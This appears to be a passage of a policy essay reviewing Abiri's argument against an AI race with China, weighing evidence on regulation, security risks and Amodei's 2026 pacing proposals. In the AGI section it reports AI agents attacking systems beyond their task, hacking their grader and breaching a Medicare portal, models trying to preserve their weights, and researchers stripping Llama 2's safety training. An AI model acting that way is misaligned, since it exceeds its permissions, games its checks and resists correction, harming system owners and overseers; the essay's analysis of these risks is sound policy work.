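Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a regulatory sandbox for financial products, similar to what Cruz wants for AI. By Abiri's account, it shortened the time to authorisation by 40 percent compared with the regulator's standard process, and participating firms raised 15 percent more funding. Firms that successfully completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as firms outside the sandbox, but investors may have preferred the kind of firm that passes. The 40 percent figure shows that a simple approval process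 is faster than a cumbersome one, but it doesn't show whether firms move faster with an approval process than without any.

The drug industry gives a similar result. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. The reform set deadlines for reviews and charged drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. Abiri infers that shared rules and a predictable timetable can be quicker than case-by-case negotiation, and the figures support him. But even the improved review takes longer than the average American AI lead over China, and it begins only after years of clinical trials.

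Abiri's environmental evidence does concern new requirements. The Porter hypothesis, which the economist Michael Porter developed with Claas van der Linde in 1995, holds that well-designed environmental standards prompt companies to innovate, and that the gains can offset part of the cost of complying or even exceed it. Abiri cites a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb as confirmation that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation". According to his own footnote, the meta-analysis instead found that strict but flexible regulation typically raises productivity. Another review he cites, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technologies.

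California's zero-emission mandate pushed carmakers toward the electric cars it required. By analogy, an AI safety rule should lead to better testing and more reliable models. These improvements are worth having, and customers may pay for them, but they would not necessarily help a country develop more capable models sooner.

Abiri himself gives the main counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis and raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. The burden fell hardest on the smallest firms. The leading AI companies are among the richest in the world, so a rule that ruined a start-up might barely delay OpenAI or Google, although it could still reduce the number of future competitors.

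Abiri cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. He presents this as evidence about AI, but the survey concerned digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He also cites IBM, which cut the time it took to clear data for use in AI by about 60 percent by adopting industry standards, with no government inspector involved. His evidence on Europe, from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is stronger. Bradford accepts that digital rules impose real costs, especially on smaller firms, but attributes most of Europe's technology gap to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. This explains the gap better than Cruz's comparison of two continents' growth. It also fits a British survey in which 43 percent of technology founders were considering moving their headquarters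 abroad, since the survey pointed to shortages of capital and skilled staff.

China offers the most direct evidence on AI. Drawing on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Abiri reports that regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for roughly six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. The case supports Abiri's point that China regulates too, but it is also his clearest example of a rule that delayed an AI developer. The delay was almost as long as the average gap between the United States and China.

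Later reviews were quicker. Eleven companies had approval by September 4, 2023, less than three weeks after China's generative AI rules took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri says most leading models passed within weeks once companies had standardized their paperwork. Delays of a few weeks cannot explain why DeepSeek was eight months behind in 2026. The quicker reviews suggest that much of the delay from a new rule comes at the start, while regulators and companies learn how to apply it.

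A rule's effect on the lead also depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. A company waiting for permission to release one model can keep training the next, so if every American model had to wait two months, the lead would shrink by two months in total, not by two months per model. A rule that slowed research itself would do more harm over time, though perhaps less than its opponents fear. If American research ran 10 percent slower and China's pace did not change, a seven-month lead would take almost six years to disappear. If it ran 50 percent slower, the lead would be gone in 14 months.

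These calculations assume that China makes its progress independently. To the extent that it copies US developers, delaying a model's release slows both countries, because rivals cannot distil the model or learn from its success until they can use it.

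## Whether deregulation weakens security, and what Abiri would do instead

Even a lasting lead makes a country safer only if its benefits outweigh the dangers of winning it. Abiri tests the Net Security Benefit Assumption, which his paper labels the "Net Strategic Benefit Assumption", against the threats in the three periods that Dario Amodei described to the Senate. Counting from July 2023, Amodei's periods for cyberattacks and biological weapons had both ended by the summer of 2026. The threats have followed the order he gave but come later than he expected. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that cyber risks had arrived and that biological risks might soon follow, with risks from autonomous AI after them.

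For each threat, Abiri names rules that he says would reduce it. His argument works only if he is right about that and if the Regulation Sacrifice would remove those rules or stop governments from adopting them.

### Disinformation and cyberattacks

Most of Abiri's near-term chapter is about disinformation. His examples include a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved stock markets in May 2023, and a fabricated video of Joe Biden swearing, which drew 28 million views without a label. He takes three remedies from the legal literature. Provenance standards attach a tamper-evident record to a photo or video, so anyone can check where it came from and how it was edited. Disclosure rules require social media platforms to explain how their algorithms promote content. Liability makes platforms pay for harm they could have foreseen. Section 230 is the American law that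 shields platforms from lawsuits over users' posts, and one proposal would limit its protection to platforms that take reasonable steps against unlawful use.

In 2023, AI companies voluntarily committed to labeling AI-generated content. Abiri reports that few did so on a large scale, which is a fair argument for making labels compulsory. But labels do little against a determined forger, who can use a tool that doesn't add them. Abiri also writes that some methods detect deepfakes with more than 95 percent accuracy. His source is OpenAI's account of a classifier that recognizes images from the company's own DALL·E generator, and a propagandist can use a different generator.

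These rules mostly bind platforms, so a government could enforce all of them and still let OpenAI or Google train models as fast as they liked. A moderate who objects only to rules on model development can therefore accept all of them. But they do count against the strong version of the case for speed. The ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 would probably have blocked one of Abiri's examples, California's disclosure rule for political advertisements made with AI.

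Abiri says much of this also applies to cybersecurity, but he doesn't show how. Labeling videos does nothing to stop ransomware. Liability might help if it applied to the makers of AI models or insecure software, but he discusses liability for platforms.

Attackers are already using AI. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, CyberScoop reported. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek. The British agency said attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. An American safety rule could address the resale by requiring companies to verify their customers and watch for abuse. But it could not recall open models that attackers had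 already downloaded, or bind a Chinese developer that releases new ones. The British agency also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, so rules for network owners might achieve more than rules for AI laboratories.

Abiri's evidence on diffusion therefore limits the benefit of safety rules as well as the benefit of a lead. If rivals match each new capability within months, a lead brings little advantage, and a rule that keeps a dangerous capability out of American models protects people for only a few months, until someone else releases it. In the two-country game, fast diffusion shrinks both the advantage *v* that a country gains by dropping its own rules and the danger *h* that it adds. A few months can still matter, because defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools.

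### Biological misuse

In the medium term, the threat is that AI will let many more people use biology to cause mass harm. Abiri cites a RAND report which found that language models lower the education and knowledge barriers that used to keep non-experts out. He wants developers to test models before releasing them, suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments to agree on how to control open-weight models.

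Screening DNA orders fits the threat well because it works whichever AI model a customer has consulted. It also doesn't slow AI developers, since it applies to the companies that make DNA. Defenders of the race can support it, as Trump's AI Action Plan did in July 2025 when it called for federally funded research institutions to use only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers.

The same plan encouraged open-weight models, and on this it and Abiri do disagree. A company that hosts its own model can monitor, update or withdraw it, but nobody can do that once people have copied the weights. Abiri cites researchers who cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. Still, banning open weights in one country would achieve little while developers elsewhere publish models only a few months behind the best closed ones. Abiri accepts that countries acting alone will probably fail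 and calls for international coordination. That is a reason to negotiate, but it also weakens his claim that a country is safer keeping its rules whatever its rivals do.

Testing depends most directly on whether governments regulate AI laboratories. Abiri says that racing discourages red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The claim is plausible, but he cites a passage on red-teaming from Biden's 2023 executive order that offers no evidence about competition. Elsewhere in the paper, he cites a better source, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, who noted that competition after ChatGPT's release pushed companies to compromise their own safety standards.

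### Artificial general intelligence

Abiri fears that AGI could pursue goals its developers never intended, and that countries in a race would deploy it before anyone had solved this problem, which researchers call "alignment". When he wrote, much of the evidence came from staged experiments, and he sometimes overstated it. For example, he says that current models "already attempt to preserve" their weights during training, but the Anthropic researchers he cites called their own setup artificial.

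The evidence from 2026 is stronger. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and according to Information Age the government heard about it only in September. A legal duty to report such incidents promptly would have addressed that delay without slowing any research.

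Abiri answers three arguments for reaching AGI quickly. One is that democracies must get there before authoritarian states do, so that the technology carries democratic values. He replies that being first does not make a country safe, because models leak. "The Llama-3 weights leaked within days," he writes, and adds that "the Orca-2025 incident" showed how quickly containment fails. But Meta released the weights of Llama 3 openly in April 2024, so there was nothing to leak. His footnote cites the March 2023 leak of the original LLaMA, which Meta had meant for approved researchers. He neither describes the Orca incident nor gives a source for it, so it does not support his case.

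One leak of a model that many outsiders already held does not show that a closely guarded model would leak. Theft is still a serious danger, so even a country committed to the race should want a safety rule requiring strict laboratory security, if only to keep its lead. Abiri's better reply is that a democracy cannot give its values to a system it cannot control. This argument does not depend on leaks.

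Another argument for speed is that safety researchers need the most advanced models, because they cannot study failures that weaker models do not have. Abiri answers that researchers already have such models and still cannot fix them, so they need better theory rather than more advanced models. He adds that rules need not stop research, and points to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA work that were stricter for riskier experiments. Decades of research followed without a reported public health incident. The precautions may explain that record, but the hazard may also have been small from the start.

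Amodei's account of the same problem is more persuasive. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, researchers' need for advanced models to study was a reason for speed until recently, but is now a reason to slow down. It could be a reason for speed again if the next dangers appear only in the next models.

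The remaining argument, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that a leader's advantage compounds as AI improves itself, while discoveries about safety spread to everyone. On this view, a country that slows down to work on safety gives up its position and helps its rivals. Abiri replies that early regulation of chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied. For chemical weapons, however, he cites only the text of the treaty, and these weapons, unlike self-improving AI, do not help their owners design better ones. He also says that the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 shows regulatory leadership turning into strategic advantage, but his source is a 2022 Accenture report, which predates the declaration and describes what companies expected to gain from managing AI responsibly.

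Abiri could have drawn the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's point, because safety discoveries that reach a rival make the rival's systems less dangerous to everyone, including the country that paid for the research. In the two-country game, these discoveries reduce *e*, the harm from abroad.

All three replies depend on the claim that mistakes with AGI couldn't be corrected, because nobody could recall or contain a misaligned system. Abiri cites a mathematical proof as showing that containment is impossible, but it shows only that no general procedure can judge every possible program. Engineers might still be able to contain a particular one. He also says that precautionary rules have few downsides if AGI never arrives. That may be true, but the defenders of speed worry about what happens if AGI does arrive and a less careful country builds it first.

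### What racing does to rivals

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, philosophers whom Abiri cites, address that case in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They prefer cooperation, perhaps supported by deterrence.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how a race could lead to war even if every system did what its makers wanted. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is falling behind might hand nuclear decisions to machines. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two rivals might each believe they would win a war. A government might also strike early if it feared its rival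 would soon be able to find its submarines or block its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could overcome countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues answer that even a mistaken fear could make a government quick to attack.

Abiri says less about this danger, which his remedy does not fully address. A country that tested every model carefully could still frighten its rivals by improving its models very fast. Safety rules reduce accidents and misuse, but calming a rival requires slower progress or an agreement that both sides can check.

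Supporters of racing China have a strong reply, which is that a large lead gives a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, can spend several months on alignment at the most dangerous stage and still finish first. If he is right, moving fast now allows more caution later, and early rules could use up the lead that a country will need at that stage.

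The plan works only if the leader uses its lead to pause. American developers race each other as well as China, so a company that paused for six months would lose customers to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. Some authority would have to make them all pause together. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of AGI development before a pause was needed. If it doesn't, his argument for a large lead also requires binding rules at home, and a government would be wise to have them ready before the dangerous stage begins.

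### Abiri's alternatives

Abiri calls his contribution "diagnostic" and says he is not arguing for any particular regulatory approach. He does suggest different tools for different periods: platform liability for disinformation, international coordination for biological risks, and controls before deployment for AGI. These suggestions are sensible, but he leaves the hardest choices open: who would test an AGI system, what result would block its deployment, and what a country should do if its rival refuses to test.

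Abiri refers readers to other scholars for fuller alternatives to the arms race. The law professor Tiffany Li, in *Ending the AI Race* (2025), offers "regulatory collaboration" as an alternative account of what countries are doing. As Abiri presents it, her approach starts from the vulnerabilities that countries share. Governments would work together on AI rules, and each country's safeguards would count as a gain for the others. This suits the biological threat, where every country has reason to fear the same misuse. It fits his AGI chapter less easily. He writes there that AGI development is extraordinarily difficult to monitor because it takes place inside commercial clouds, but a few pages later he relies on countries verifying each other's safety measures.

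Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the race for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They expect people to stay in control and doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea for policy. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb accidents and misuse. For example, they would strengthen network defences and the screening of biological supplies rather than rely on keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them. The British cyber agency's advice fits this approach well.

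Their essay conflicts with Abiri's AGI chapter. He says a society gets one chance to align AGI, so governments must act before deployment. They think societies can keep learning from failures, and they warn that strict controls designed for superintelligence could concentrate power and make society less resilient. Abiri can cite the essay alongside his own argument because both reject the arms race, but the two positions imply opposite advice for a legislator deciding whether to license advanced models or restrict open weights.

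### Binding rules for a country that still wants to win

Amodei accepts much of the case for racing but still wants Congress to regulate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His September plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls.

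In November Amodei outlined a law that, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), would require companies to assess the risks of every frontier model, including models they use only internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for biological, cyber and national security dangers and for loss of control. The government could block a release or even a training run. Amodei had considered capping the computing power companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers to stop models that reach a given level of ability without matching safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

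Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

The longer wait would delay a laboratory's research by roughly 45 days if the laboratory had to work without any AI for all 90. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so a laboratory without that help would do about 45 days' worth of its usual research in that time. The real delay would be shorter, because the laboratory could keep using its older models. Even at 45 days each, it would take nearly five waits to use up a seven-month lead, even if Chinese developers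 lost no time themselves. As AI takes over more of the research, each wait would cause a longer delay, up to the full 90 days, but the rule would then also do the most to stop AI from improving itself out of control.

Amodei and Abiri reach similar conclusions from opposite beliefs about the lead. Abiri thinks a lead is too short to be worth racing for, while Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Both could be wrong if a lead is valuable but short, because a country would then have good reason to protect every month of it.

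Some critics find the plan too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants development to stop and calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that it would take only six more generations of models to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a critical level of ability. Six waits would then add 12 weeks. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pushes its competitors to race too by trying to lead on safety from the front of the field.

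David Sacks, objecting from the other side, calls the November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). People who favour regulation share some of this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Amodei himself wrote in September that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would suit a company in the lead.

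The details of Amodei's proposal answer part of the charge. He opposes having federal law override stricter state laws or protect companies from lawsuits, both of which a company seeking shelter would want. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that obeying it should not shield a company that fails to take reasonable care. OpenAI's essay, published the same day, is easier on the industry. Parekh notes that it calls for shared limits on superintelligence but gives the government no role and includes no means of enforcement.

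Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability lets companies move at their own speed and makes them pay for the harm they cause, and Abiri wants more of it too. It works best when harm is frequent, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for, as with a stolen password or a faulty medical tool. A pandemic, or an AI system that nobody can switch off, would cost more than any company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to take care.
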